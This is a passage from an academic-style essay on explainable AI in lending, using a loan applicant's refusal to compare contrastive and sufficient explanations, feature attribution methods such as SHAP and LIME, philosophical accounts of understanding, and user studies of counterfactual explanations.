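A minimal sufficient explanation is a group of inputs whose actual values guarantee the output whatever the other inputs are, and which loses that guarantee if any member is removed. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that each type of explanation determines the other. A minimal sufficient group includes at least one input from every minimal contrastive group, and no input that could be dropped without missing one of those groups. The same is true with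 the two types swapped.

Sara's case shows why. She has four minimal contrastive groups: income alone, savings alone, debt alone, and region together with guarantor. A group that guarantees her refusal must include savings, because otherwise her savings could rise and get her a loan. For the same reason, it must include income, debt, and either region or guarantor. She therefore has two minimal sufficient groups, one with region and one with guarantor. Her individual causes, which are income, savings, and debt, appear in both groups. Region and guarantor, which are parts of causes, each appear in only one, and title appears in neither. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states the general rule that an input belongs to some minimal sufficient group exactly when it belongs to some minimal contrastive one.

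The proof does not extend to a more specific foil. If Sara asks why she did not get a low-rate loan, her contrastive groups are just income, savings and debt. Those three figures guarantee that she does not get the low rate, but they do not guarantee a refusal, because she would still get a high-rate loan if she lived in a listed region and had a guarantor.

How hard it is to find the full list depends on the type of model. For a single decision tree with yes-or-no inputs, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) gives a method that finds every minimal contrastive explanation in polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Sufficient explanations are harder to find. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), finding the smallest one is NP-hard even for a decision tree, and harder still for a neural network. Nobody knows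 a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and such a method would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

Someone who suspects a single input may not need the list. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, study how to check whether a sensitive input appears in any explanation. Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025), in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness*, show that it is quick to check whether an input appears in every minimal sufficient group, even for a neural network. This check shows whether the input is an individual cause, and it only requires changing that input and running the model again. It is hard in general to check whether an input appears in at least one group, and so is at least part of a cause.

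### What solvers can handle

Listing every minimal contrastive explanation is feasible for some realistic models. In 2020, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues did this for every case in six datasets, five about people or their loans and one about emails. Their models were ensembles with 50 small trees for each possible output. Loans from LendingClub had about 2 explanations each, which took a tenth of a second to find. People in a German credit dataset had an average of about 67 each, which took 17 seconds and 748 calls to the solver.

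Neural networks are more difficult. The solvers in the 2026 experiments found one minimal contrastive explanation for each prediction in an average of 0.06 seconds, but the networks had only 24 hidden neurons. On tree ensembles, Ignatiev and colleagues also tried to list every counterfactual that changed the fewest possible inputs. In 428 of 3,755 cases, the program had not finished after five minutes, and one of the completed lists had 17,697 entries. Such a list is longer than a list of causes because it counts different values of the same inputs separately.

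Two recent methods work on much larger networks by relaxing their requirements, but neither produces a complete list of causes. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method that finds hundreds of counterfactuals for networks with hundreds of thousands of neurons, using a definition that allows for questions the solver cannot settle. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) compute sufficient explanations for large networks that may not be minimal, and measure how far from minimal they could be.

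A bank could also choose a model that is easier to analyse. A neural additive model uses a separate small network to score each input, then adds up the scores. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reduces the number of solver queries needed for such models from exponential to logarithmic, though its authors say that solvers still cannot handle state-of-the-art networks. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) extends the approach to models in which a few inputs interact, and to contrastive explanations. In these models, a group of inputs is contrastive if its members could add enough to the score to change the output.

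Sara's model is of this kind. Her gap is 4 points. Region and guarantor can together add 4 points, title can add nothing, clearing her debt can add 20, and income and savings can add points without a fixed limit. She could work out her whole list of causes from these few numbers.

### Whether a searchable database is enough

Baron's searchable database would work well for someone with a specific suspicion. Sara could look up "region" and find that it was part of a cause together with "guarantor". *ExplAIner* (2026) describes a similar tool, a language for querying classification models, including about their minimal contrastive explanations. With a tool like this, the bank could compute answers on request instead of storing the whole list.

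A searchable database of causes would work less well when a simple rule produces a long list of them. Suppose a form has 20 yes-or-no boxes, the bank lends to anyone who ticks at least 10, and an applicant ticks none. Every group of 10 boxes is then a minimal cause of the refusal, so the database has 184,756 entries, and every box the applicant looks up will be part of a cause. The search results are correct, but the applicant would learn far more from being told that they need to tick any 10 boxes.

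Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva propose a more informative kind of entry, which states what has to change, what has to stay the same and what makes no difference. For Sara, one entry would be that she would get a high-rate loan if her income were 64 and her savings and debt stayed the same, whatever her region, guarantor or title. This entry covers many possible forms. But she might conclude that her region had nothing to do with the refusal, when the entry implies only that her region would not matter if her income were 64.

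Baron is now leading a project to build explanations based on interventions. According to the University of Melbourne's *An interventionist approach to explainable AI*, participants will rate both these explanations and counterfactual ones on how helpful, trustworthy, informative and understandable they are. The ratings could show whether people like using a list of causes. The researchers would also have to check whether participants find the relevant entry and interpret it correctly to learn whether they can use the list to contest a decision.

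A database's positive answers are also easier to check than its negative ones. If it lists race as part of a cause, anyone who can run the model can confirm this by trying the values in the entry. If it does not list race, Alex has to trust that the bank searched every group and left nothing out. For a large neural network, the solver may run out of time before it settles the question, and the database should then report that the answer is unknown.

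## Whether understanding requires true belief, and whether true belief is enough

Even if the bank carefully lists the causes of its model's decision, Sara may prefer a shorter story that makes sense to her. Suppose the model gives no weight to professional titles, but the bank's letter says it refused her because people without a title tend to have less stable careers. She finds this convincing because it fits what she has always suspected about banks. She stops wondering why she was refused, though she has learned nothing true about the reason.

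Baron distinguishes genuine understanding from perceived understanding, the feeling that one understands, which people easily mistake for the real thing. He argues that an explanation must do more than seem plausible, because people can find it compelling when it is familiar or offers a clear plan of action, and neither makes it true. He thinks explainable AI should, at least sometimes, inform people about how a model works, which means giving them true beliefs about causes. Sara has a practical reason to agree, since acting on the letter would not get her a loan.

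Some critics think that a true belief about causes is not enough for understanding, and others think that understanding does not require one.

### Beliefs that are true by luck

Suppose the bank's explanation tool prints "income" for everyone without examining the model. Sara's income did cause the bank to refuse her, so she ends up with a true belief, and by Baron's definition she has partial causal understanding. Philosophers call this epistemic luck. *Folk Attributions of Understanding*, by Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, gives the example of a stopped watch that happens to show the right time.

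Philosophers widely agree that luck of this kind prevents knowledge, but they disagree about whether it prevents understanding. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines someone who reads about the Comanche people's dominance of the southern plains in a history book that is accurate only by chance. The reader can answer every question about the subject correctly, and Kvanvig thinks that is enough for understanding, wherever the answers came from. Alison Hills also allows that a person can understand by luck.

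Duncan Pritchard accepts only some of these cases, a position that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* calls partial compatibility with luck. He imagines a man who finds his house on fire and asks someone in uniform what caused it. Pritchard thinks the man does not understand why the house is burning if he asks a costumed partygoer who guesses correctly. If he instead asks the only real fire officer in a crowd of costumed partygoers, Pritchard thinks he does understand, although he lacks knowledge because he could so easily have asked the wrong person. The bank's tool is like the partygoer who guesses. If the bank had ten tools, only one of which tested the inputs, and Sara happened to choose that one, she would be more like the man who asked the real officer.

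Stephen Grimm and Khalifa, by contrast, treat understanding why something happened as a kind of knowledge. According to Grimm, luck that rules out knowledge also rules out understanding. Khalifa ranks understanding by how close it is to scientific knowledge, so on his view luck at least lowers the degree of someone's understanding.

The tool in Sara's case is right about everyone this bank refuses, because a large enough income would get anyone a loan. The tool matches the model only by luck, though, since it would still print "income" if the bank switched to a model that ignored income. Baron's causal certification would help, because whoever certifies a method has to show why its answers will be true, and this gives applicants a reason to believe them. But his definition of understanding does not require Sara's belief to come from a certified method.

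A lucky true belief helps Sara plan her next application as well as knowledge would, provided she keeps it. But if she contests the decision and a clerk tells her that her income had nothing to do with it, she has no good reason to disagree and no evidence to show anyone else. Even Kvanvig might hesitate to say that she understands, because she has learned only one word, while the reader in his example can answer many connected questions.

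### Knowing the causes without being able to use them

Now suppose Sara can recite the full list of causes, which she learned from a reliable source. She then has full causal understanding by Baron's definition. But she still does not know how much each cause matters, so she cannot tell a friend whether another 5 in income would have helped.

Philosophers discuss a similar case in which a parent tells a young child that faulty wiring burned their house down. The child gets a true belief about the cause from someone who knows it. Most of these philosophers think she does not understand why the house burned down, because she could not say what would have prevented the fire or apply what she has learned to another house.

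Hills accounts for such cases by requiring abilities as well as true belief. These abilities include following an explanation, giving one in one's own words and drawing conclusions about relevantly similar cases, according to *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024). Sara can probably do the first two, but she can't draw a conclusion about a relevantly similar case, such as an application like hers with an income of 65.

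Baron says genuine understanding involves capacities as well as true beliefs, and he presents true belief about a cause only as a necessary condition for understanding why. But his definition of full causal understanding mentions only beliefs, so a person can meet this definition and still lack the genuine understanding he wants explanations to provide.

He could reply that Sara just needs more true beliefs, such as the belief that each extra thousand of income adds a point. For most people, these beliefs would be enough. But someone could memorise the bank's whole formula and still be unable to work out a score with it, so the ability to use the formula is something more than true belief.

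Speith and colleagues sort the abilities that matter for explainable AI into six clusters. Knowing the causes helps with some of these abilities much more than with others.

| Ability | What it would mean for Sara | Is the list of causes enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising | Seeing that the output was a refusal | She doesn't need it |
| Assessing | Judging whether the refusal was improper | Often |
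| Predicting | Saying what an income of 65 would lead to | No |
| Intervening | Finding a change that would get her a loan | No, but it tells her where to look |
| Explaining | Saying how her inputs led to the refusal | Only for a partial explanation |
| Designing | Specifying a model that works in the same way | No |

The clusters are ordered roughly from least to most demanding, with intervening and explaining on the same level. Speith and colleagues do not think explanations should always aim for the most demanding clusters. A rejected job applicant who wants to know whether the decision was unfair needs to assess whether protected characteristics influenced it, and she can do that without being able to design a hiring system. This fits Baron's emphasis on contesting decisions, since a list of causes helps most with assessing.

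Researchers can also test abilities directly, for example by asking people to predict outputs for new inputs, but people can pass such a test without understanding the model. Suppose people with the title Dr usually get loans because they usually earn more. A loan broker who has noticed this pattern could predict the bank's decisions well while falsely believing that the title itself affects the model's decisions. Speith and colleagues note that prediction does not always require causal knowledge. The broker's mistake would become apparent only if the broker advised a client to change title and nothing else. Abilities therefore cannot replace true beliefs about causes, and a good test of understanding would include questions about interventions.

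### Simple stand-ins for the model

Other philosophers think truth is too strict a requirement. Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that explanations in the traditional sense must be true, and that opaque models often make this impossible. Even someone who has all the weights of a neural network cannot trace a decision to particular causal paths through its layers. Páez proposes aiming for understanding instead, because a person can understand something while holding some false beliefs about it. On a moderate version of this view, which Kvanvig holds, only the central claims on which someone's understanding rests have to be true.

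The argument from causal paths does not apply to Sara's question, because she wants to know which inputs made the difference, and anyone who can run the model can test that without following what happens inside it. Páez adds that many opaque models involve randomness, but much of it occurs in training, and a trained model can still give the same output every time it receives the same form. So people can form true beliefs about which inputs were causes. The better reason to tolerate falsehood is that the whole truth may be too complicated to take in.

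Many methods explain an opaque model by fitting a simpler one to it. A well-known example is LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016. It makes many altered copies of a person's inputs, runs the opaque model on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results, counting the copies nearest to the original most heavily. The weights in this sum serve as the explanation.

Suppose the bank applies such a method to Sara's points. The stand-in gives the right weights to income, savings and debt, and no weight to title. But it cannot reproduce the 4-point bonus for region and guarantor together, because a weighted sum gives each a separate weight. If the copies contain all four combinations equally often, and the method counts them equally, the best fit adds 2 points for each and subtracts 1 from everybody.

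| Listed region | Guarantor | Model's points | Stand-in's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 60 | 59 |
| yes | no | 60 | 61 |
| no | yes | 60 | 61 |
| yes | yes | 64 | 63 |

The stand-in is never wrong by more than a point. But it implies that Sara would still have been 1 point short with both a listed region and a guarantor, when she would have got a loan. It also implies that a listed region alone would have gained her 2 points, when it would have gained her nothing.

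*SIDEs* (Sullivan 2024) discusses the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's claim that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". If a stand-in always agreed with the opaque model, the bank could use the stand-in and throw the opaque model away. So if the bank still needs the opaque model, the stand-in must disagree with it somewhere. Critics conclude that these explanations are rationalisations, which give plausible reasons for an output that the model reached in some other way. When the stakes are high, Rudin would rather institutions use models that people can understand directly. Her argument shows that a stand-in such as Sara's, which is right about four inputs out of six, is wrong about something, but not that it is wrong about what a particular person wants to know.

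Sullivan reports that the philosopher Will Fleisher defends these methods by comparing them with idealisations in science. The ideal gas law assumes that gas particles do not interact. This is false, but the law still explains a good deal about how gases behave. Fleisher argues that feature attributions idealise in a similar way, because they simplify the model, pick out the inputs that made a difference and focus on one causal pattern. Catherine Elgin had already argued that idealisations in science are "felicitous falsehoods" that are essential to understanding the world.

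Sullivan accepts the comparison but points out that idealisations can fail. In 2021, the Dutch health institute modelled the spread of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, it limited the spread of nitrogen from roads to 5 kilometres but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. The model therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the institute later had to drop the simplification.

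Sullivan separates good idealisations from bad ones using the philosopher Michael Strevens's principle that an idealisation should distort only what makes no difference to the thing it explains. Interactions between gas particles can be ignored at low pressure and high temperature because they have almost no effect on pressure or volume, which physicists can confirm by adding the interactions to the equations. But how far nitrogen travels from a road makes a large difference to who is responsible for it, so an explanation of responsibility should not distort that distance.

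Sullivan first tests whether the idealisation suits the explanation's purpose, then checks the explanation against several rules, two of which matter most here. The first requires the stand-in to give the same output as the model for every input. The second, elimination, requires the model's decision to stay the same when the inputs that the explanation treats as irrelevant are removed. Sara's stand-in breaks the first rule because it outputs a refusal where the model approves a loan. It satisfies the second because title is the only input it treats as irrelevant, and removing title doesn't change the model's decision.

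Existing methods do not do well on either. Sullivan cites an experiment in which the best method agreed with the opaque model about 85% of the time, and thinks that even 80% may be too low for claims about causes. Sullivan knew of no direct test of elimination, but other researchers had built models for which LIME and SHAP concealed the most important input. Counterfactual explanations can fail too. Each one is true of the model, but choosing it over the others implies that the changes it describes are the relevant ones, which may be false.

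The elimination rule can be read in two ways. In the feature attribution that compared Sara with the average applicant, her savings scored 0. If "taking away" her savings means replacing them with the average of 20, she is still refused and the explanation passes. If it means letting her savings take any value, the explanation fails, because savings of 24 would get her a loan. The second reading is in effect Baron's intervention test, and only this reading would keep Sara from concluding that her savings made no difference.

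The last stage of Sullivan's test concerns the person who receives the explanation. Physicists know which parts of the gas law are false, so they don't conclude that gas particles never collide, but Sara doesn't know this about her explanation. It could mislead her even if the bank doesn't mean it to. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) argues that explanations can deceive people unintentionally, through the limits of a method and through people's own biases. However, *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes a dilemma between explanations that are faithful to the model but nobody can use, and easy stories with little connection to what the model did.

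Baron's condition applies to Sara's beliefs, not to every sentence of the explanation, so a partly false explanation can still meet it. If she asks about income, then according to the stand-in she needs another 5, when 4 would be enough. Her belief that income was a cause is still true, and following the advice would get her a loan. If she asks about her region, the stand-in gives her a false belief about what moving would do. The bank could prevent this by telling her that the stand-in treats the inputs as if they worked separately, and that their combined effects may differ.

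### When feature attributions suggest false causes

A feature attribution can be calculated correctly and still lead people to false beliefs about causes. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves how serious this problem can be for methods with two properties. First, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for a person and its average output. Second, if a model adds up separate contributions from its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own contribution. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two popular methods, have both properties.

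The problem already appears with a single input. For example, a bank might use a model whose only input is income, and lend to anyone who gets at least 55 points. Half of its past applicants earned 40 and half earned 80. Sara earns 60. Because income is the only input, its score must equal the difference between Sara's points and the average. The bank could have any of the four models below, each of which is linear between the incomes shown.

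| Model | Points at 40 | At 50 | At 60 (Sara) | At 70 | At 80 | Average | Income's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| D | 40 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 100 | 70 | −20 |

Income scores 0 in models A, B and C, but it has no effect in A, a rise of 5 would get Sara a loan in B, and she would have to earn less to get one in C. B and D treat incomes from 40 to 70 identically, yet income scores differently in the two. The score compares Sara with people who earn 40 or 80, and how the model treats them may have no bearing on how it treats people who earn about 60.

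Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is general. For any two ways a model might respond to small changes in an input, there are two models that respond in those different ways but give the input the same score. So no rule for interpreting the scores can guarantee better results than guessing across all such models. The theorem assumes that inputs vary continuously, that the comparison group includes values outside the range of interest, and that the possible models include fairly flexible ones, as neural networks do. It does not apply if we know that the model is a weighted sum, in which case the scores are reliable.

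The theorem concerns the worst case, so it leaves open how often scores mislead in practice. For one simple family of curves, Bilodeau and colleagues show that the sign of the score gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and used the scores to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour on inputs close to the person's, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, though not on images.

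This is compatible with the success of Shapley scores in the LendingClub experiment by Chen and colleagues. They reset inputs to the average, and Shapley scores measure a comparison with the average. The scores are less useful to someone who wants to know what a small rise in income would do.

Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to run the model on changed inputs, which is also how Baron would look for causes. Suppose a model's output never changes by more than its input does, and we want to detect whether changing an input by up to 5% can move the output by 1%. By their formula, five runs at random values would detect this about 92% of the time for one input. For ten inputs that may work in combination, they calculate that detecting it more than 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 runs.

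The opposite mistake can also occur, where an input that made no difference gets a high score. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two yes-or-no inputs, where the person the explanation is about has "yes" for both.

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 |
| yes | no | 1 |
| no | yes | 1.5 |
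| no | no | −0.5 |

Changing the first input changes this person's output from 1 to 1.5, and changing the second does nothing, so the first is the only cause. To calculate the Shapley scores, we start from the average output, 0.75. Learning that the first input is "yes" raises the expected output by 0.25, to 1. But if we already know that the second input is "yes", the expected output is 1.25, and learning about the first lowers it by 0.25, to 1. These two changes average to 0, which is the first input's score. Learning about the second input raises the expected output by 0.5 if we do it before learning about the first, and doesn't change it if we do it after, so the second input's score is 0.25. Someone who read these scores as a guide to causes would wrongly conclude that the second input is a cause and the first is not.

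Létoffé and colleagues want to keep Shapley's rule for dividing credit but apply it to a different quantity, based on which inputs guarantee the output. If a group of inputs gets 1 when its values guarantee the output and 0 otherwise, the first input scores 1 and the second 0, as they should. Their criticism is now fairly common, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists conflicts with intuitive causal relevance among the known limitations of Shapley scores.

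Some conclusions from the scores are still safe. *Null importance* (2026) shows that an input that never has any effect always scores 0 under a version of Shapley scores that sets inputs by intervention. A nonzero score therefore means that the input makes a difference somewhere, though not necessarily for the person who asked, as the second input in the example shows. A score of 0 does not rule out an effect.

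In practice, the scores also depend on chance. According to *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), tools like SHAP estimate them by filling in missing values from a sample of other people's data, and so can produce different explanations of the same decision. Sara's savings would score +3 if the people in the bank's sample had average savings of 17, but −2 if their average were 22. She might read that her savings helped or hurt her, depending on the sample, even though her form and the model stayed the same.

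A surprising importance score can still be correct about the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that many popular methods give importance to inputs that have no statistical association with what the model predicts. Suppose savings look higher just after payday, and the bank's model uses the application date to correct for this. The date is unrelated to who repays, but changing it could change the output, so it can be a cause in Baron's sense. The date's score would mislead only someone who took it as a fact about repayment.

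In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a computer-checked proof that no importance ranking of correlated inputs can at once reflect the model, stay the same when the model is retrained, and avoid ties. Because training involves chance, two equally good models can rely on the same two inputs in opposite proportions, so a ranking that reflects each model must change from one to the other. In their example of a credit model, income ranks first in about half of 20 training runs and the debt-to-income ratio ranks first in the other half. They found this instability in 68% of 77 public datasets.

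They recommend averaging the scores over 25 or more models, which gives a stable answer but leaves such inputs tied. This may suit a researcher who wants to know which inputs are useful for predicting repayment. But only one model refused Sara, and the average could misdescribe it. If that model relied mostly on her income, it is true to say so, even though another training run might have produced a model that refused her mainly because of her debt ratio.

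## Experiments on what explanations lead people to believe

An explanation can be entirely true of a model and still leave its reader with false beliefs, or with no new beliefs. Only tests on people can show how often this happens, and researchers in explainable AI have run few. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanation. Only 21% of those papers included any test with users, and about 7% tested whether a specific property of the proposed method made any difference to people.

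The experiments measure three main things. In some, people name the inputs behind an output, which is the task closest to Baron's criterion. In others, people predict the outputs for new inputs, the kind of ability that some philosophers think understanding requires. In many, people rate their satisfaction with an explanation or how well they feel they understand the model. Sara could do well on one of these measures and badly on another. After reading that the bank refused her because of her income, she could name a cause, wrongly predict that an income of 62 would have been enough, and give her own understanding the highest rating.

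### Rules and examples in insulin advice

In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) used all three measures in one experiment. They asked 45 people without diabetes to imagine that they had it and were using a system that advised a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual. The researchers had written the system's rules themselves, such as a lower dose for anyone planning to drink more than one unit of alcohol. Six factors affected its advice, and another three, including mood, did not.

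Participants first saw 18 situations, each described by three factors, together with the system's advice. One group also read a rule for each situation, for instance that the system would have advised a normal dose with one unit of alcohol or less. A second group read two past examples, one where the same advice had proved correct and one where different advice had proved correct. A third group got no explanation. Everyone then saw 30 new situations, predicted the advice for each, and picked the factor they thought had decided it.

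The rules helped people name the decisive factor, but the examples did no better than no explanation. The type of explanation accounted for about 41% of the variation in naming scores, a large effect. Neither type clearly improved people's predictions. If explanations had no effect, differences between the groups at least this large would still arise about a quarter of the time (p = .264). People who read rules rated their own understanding higher than people who got no explanation. Yet across all participants, these ratings had almost no correlation with how well people predicted (−0.01) and only a weak one with how well they named the factor (0.19), which could be due to chance.

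One reason the explanations helped participants name the deciding factor without measurably improving their predictions may be that predicting takes more knowledge. Someone who remembers that alcohol decided the advice may have forgotten that the limit was one unit. Participants said afterwards that they found it hard to apply the explanations to new situations, and several wanted to know why a rule held. The experiment was also small, with about 15 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement in predictions.

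The participants' own knowledge made the results harder to interpret. Those who received no explanation still identified nearly 70% of the decisive factors, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Van der Waa and colleagues suspect that the advice was too intuitive. If so, participants identified some of the factors using common sense about health rather than knowledge of the system.

Buijsman cites this experiment to support his view that a counterfactual explains little without a rule. But as he acknowledges, the rules were themselves counterfactuals, because each described a change that would have led to different advice. They differed from the counterfactuals that Wachter and colleagues propose mainly in giving a threshold, "one unit or less", instead of a single value. The explanations that failed were the pairs of examples, which left people to work out the threshold themselves.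 The experiment is therefore better evidence for stating thresholds than against counterfactual explanations. It suggests that Sara would learn more from "an income of at least 64" than from reading about two past customers.

In a second experiment, with 45 other people, the system was wrong a third of the time. Participants found this out during practice, then chose the dose themselves after seeing the system's advice. Those who got either type of explanation followed the advice more often than those who got none, but their choices were not clearly more accurate. This is worrying if explanations are meant to help people contest decisions, because people are less likely to object to a wrong output when an explanation makes it more convincing. However, these participants were deciding whether to take advice, and people may be more critical of a decision that has gone against them.

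### Counterfactual and causal wording

Warren, Keane and Byrne compared two ways of describing the same cause. They recruited 127 people online to try an app that judged whether someone had drunk too much to drive. It used five inputs: units of alcohol, weight, time spent drinking, gender, and whether the person had a full stomach. Participants predicted the app's output for 40 practice cases and saw the right answer after each, then predicted 40 new ones without feedback.

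During practice, one group read counterfactuals, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. A second group read matching causal statements, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. The third group read only that John was over the limit.

| Average result | Counterfactual | Causal | Description only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
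| Satisfaction (out of 40) | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust (out of 40) | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

For predictions, the only statistically significant difference was the 4.6 points between the counterfactual group and the group with descriptions. Warren and colleagues report an effect size of d = 0.22 (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores), but the averages and spreads they report imply a d closer to 0.6, which would be a medium effect. The best group still got more than a third of its predictions wrong, on a question with two possible answers.

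The counterfactual and causal groups did not clearly differ in their predictions, but they differed greatly in satisfaction (d = 0.76) and trust (d = 0.88). By Baron's definition, both sentences about John provide the same partial understanding, because both identify the units he drank as a cause. So we would expect people to predict about equally well with either. But a bank that chose between them by asking customers which they liked would conclude that the counterfactual was a much better explanation. Warren and colleagues suggest that people disliked the causal statements because these only repeated a value they could already see, whereas a counterfactual supplied a new one.

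This experiment did not directly test whether people could tell causes from other inputs, because each question specified which input to consider and all five inputs affected the output. Predicting may also be easier than answering the kind of question in Baron's test. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people learned a system's decision rules. They could predict its outputs quickly and accurately, but were slower and less accurate when asked whether changing an input would change the output. A good prediction score may therefore exaggerate how well someone understands the causes.

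### Amounts and categories

Between practice and test, people's predictions improved for the two categorical inputs, gender (d = 0.50) and a full or empty stomach (d = 0.39), but not for the three numerical ones. This happened whichever explanation people had read, so it seems to be an effect of practice rather than of the explanations. It may also depend on how many values an input takes. In the cases people saw, drinking time had 60 different values and weight had 36, while each categorical input had only 2.

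If the result carries over to loans, Sara might learn most easily about the categories on her form, which are region, guarantor and title, though none of them could have got her a loan by itself. Her three individual causes, income, savings and debt, are all amounts. According to Warren and colleagues, no existing method for generating counterfactuals gives priority to categories.

A bank could replace an amount with a category, such as "too low" or "high enough". Warren and colleagues give the example of telling someone to change their credit score from bad to good, instead of from 3.4 to 4.6. For Sara, though, whether an amount is high enough depends on her other figures. An income of 64 is high enough with savings of 20 but not with savings of 10, so a label that omitted this could mislead her as soon as she spent some of her savings.

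### Overestimating one's own understanding

In psychology, the illusion of explanatory depth is people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand complex causal systems. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for this illusion in people without technical training who read SHAP scores in a spreadsheet-like display. Forty people took part in moderated sessions and another 107 online. Participants rated their own understanding lower after the researchers examined it. Buijsman adds that they drew general, typically wrong conclusions about the model from explanations of single outputs.

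Sara could easily do the same if she took her savings score of 0 to mean that the model ignores savings. A few questions about other applicants might make her doubt that she understands the model, but to understand it she would still need someone to correct her false belief.

*Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn more when they can direct the search for explanations. To keep participants from relying on common sense, the experimenters labelled the inputs A to E and the output F, without saying what the letters stood for. When a model behaves as people expect, a right answer does not show that they have understood it. Three of the five inputs affected the output, and participants had to say which. This task comes closer than the insulin experiment to testing for full causal understanding, because a perfect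 answer includes all three and leaves out the other two.

The participants were 64 students of technical subjects. They had 30 minutes to request as many sets of ten counterfactuals as they liked. Settings controlled which inputs the search would favour or leave out. These settings were fixed for one group, the system varied them at random for another, and participants in the third group chose their own.

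Students who controlled the settings explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, but learned no more. The three groups averaged between 7.4 and 7.7 out of 10 on the whole test, and did not clearly differ in how well they identified the relevant inputs. Students who controlled the settings were the most frustrated, and rated their own understanding at 3.1 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for students with fixed settings, although the two groups did about equally well.

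Earlier studies of interactive explanations had mixed results. Kölmel and colleagues report, for instance, that in 2025 Suffian and colleagues found better understanding, satisfaction and trust when people could give feedback on counterfactuals. But in many comparisons, people with an interactive display could also get more information about the model, so it was unclear whether the control or the extra information had helped them. In the 2026 experiment, all three groups had access to equivalent information, and control gave no advantage.

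This suggests that letting people search a database of causes, as Baron proposes, may not teach them much if they do not know what to look for. The evidence is limited, however. With about 21 students in each group, a moderate benefit could have gone unnoticed, and everyone did fairly well because the model was simple. The students also had no particular suspicion to check, unlike Alex, who would know to look up "race".

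Another problem is that Kölmel and colleagues took the correct answers from the formula that had generated the data, whereas the counterfactuals described a model trained on those data. Such a model can pick up a slight dependence on an irrelevant input by chance. A student who noticed this dependence would have lost marks for describing the model correctly.

### Mistaking causes in the model for causes in the world

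Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, measured how far people confuse the two. They asked 93 participants to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. The participants considered nine factors, including his level of education and whether he owned an office plant or rented a penthouse.

One group only gave their opinions. A second group was told that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group was told the same and also read a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected people with each factor to earn more, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire it in the hope of earning more.

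People who read the counterfactuals made stronger recommendations than either of the other groups. But their ratings of the factors as signs of a high salary were not clearly higher than those of people who saw only the prediction. So the counterfactuals seem to have changed what people thought would raise Tom's salary, not just what they thought went along with a high one. The effect was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation. There was no effect for education or for working in the public or private sector, which people already thought worth changing.

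A second experiment, with 271 people, found the effect again and tested a remedy. Half the participants also read a note saying that a factor correlated with a higher salary need not cause it. If they had been told about the AI system, the note added that such systems learn correlations, and if they had read counterfactuals, it also added that the explanations described these correlations. People who read both the counterfactuals and the note made recommendations no stronger than those of people who had seen only the prediction.

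Under Baron's definition, this confusion is not a mistake about the model. If the system would have changed its prediction for an owner of an office plant, anyone who believes this has correctly identified a cause of the output. How much it matters if they also believe that the plant affects salary depends on what they want. Buying a plant would be a good way for Tom to change the prediction, but it is unlikely to raise his salary. Sara mainly wants a different output from the bank's model, so she needs to know what causes that output.

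Tešić and Hahn's warning contrasts correlations with causes but does not mention that inputs can cause a model's output. If the bank attached such a warning to its list of causes, Sara might wrongly conclude that her income did not cause the refusal. It would be safer to say that the listed inputs caused the model's output but may not affect whether someone repays a loan. Neither experiment tested this kind of warning.

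### Explanations built around the expected answer

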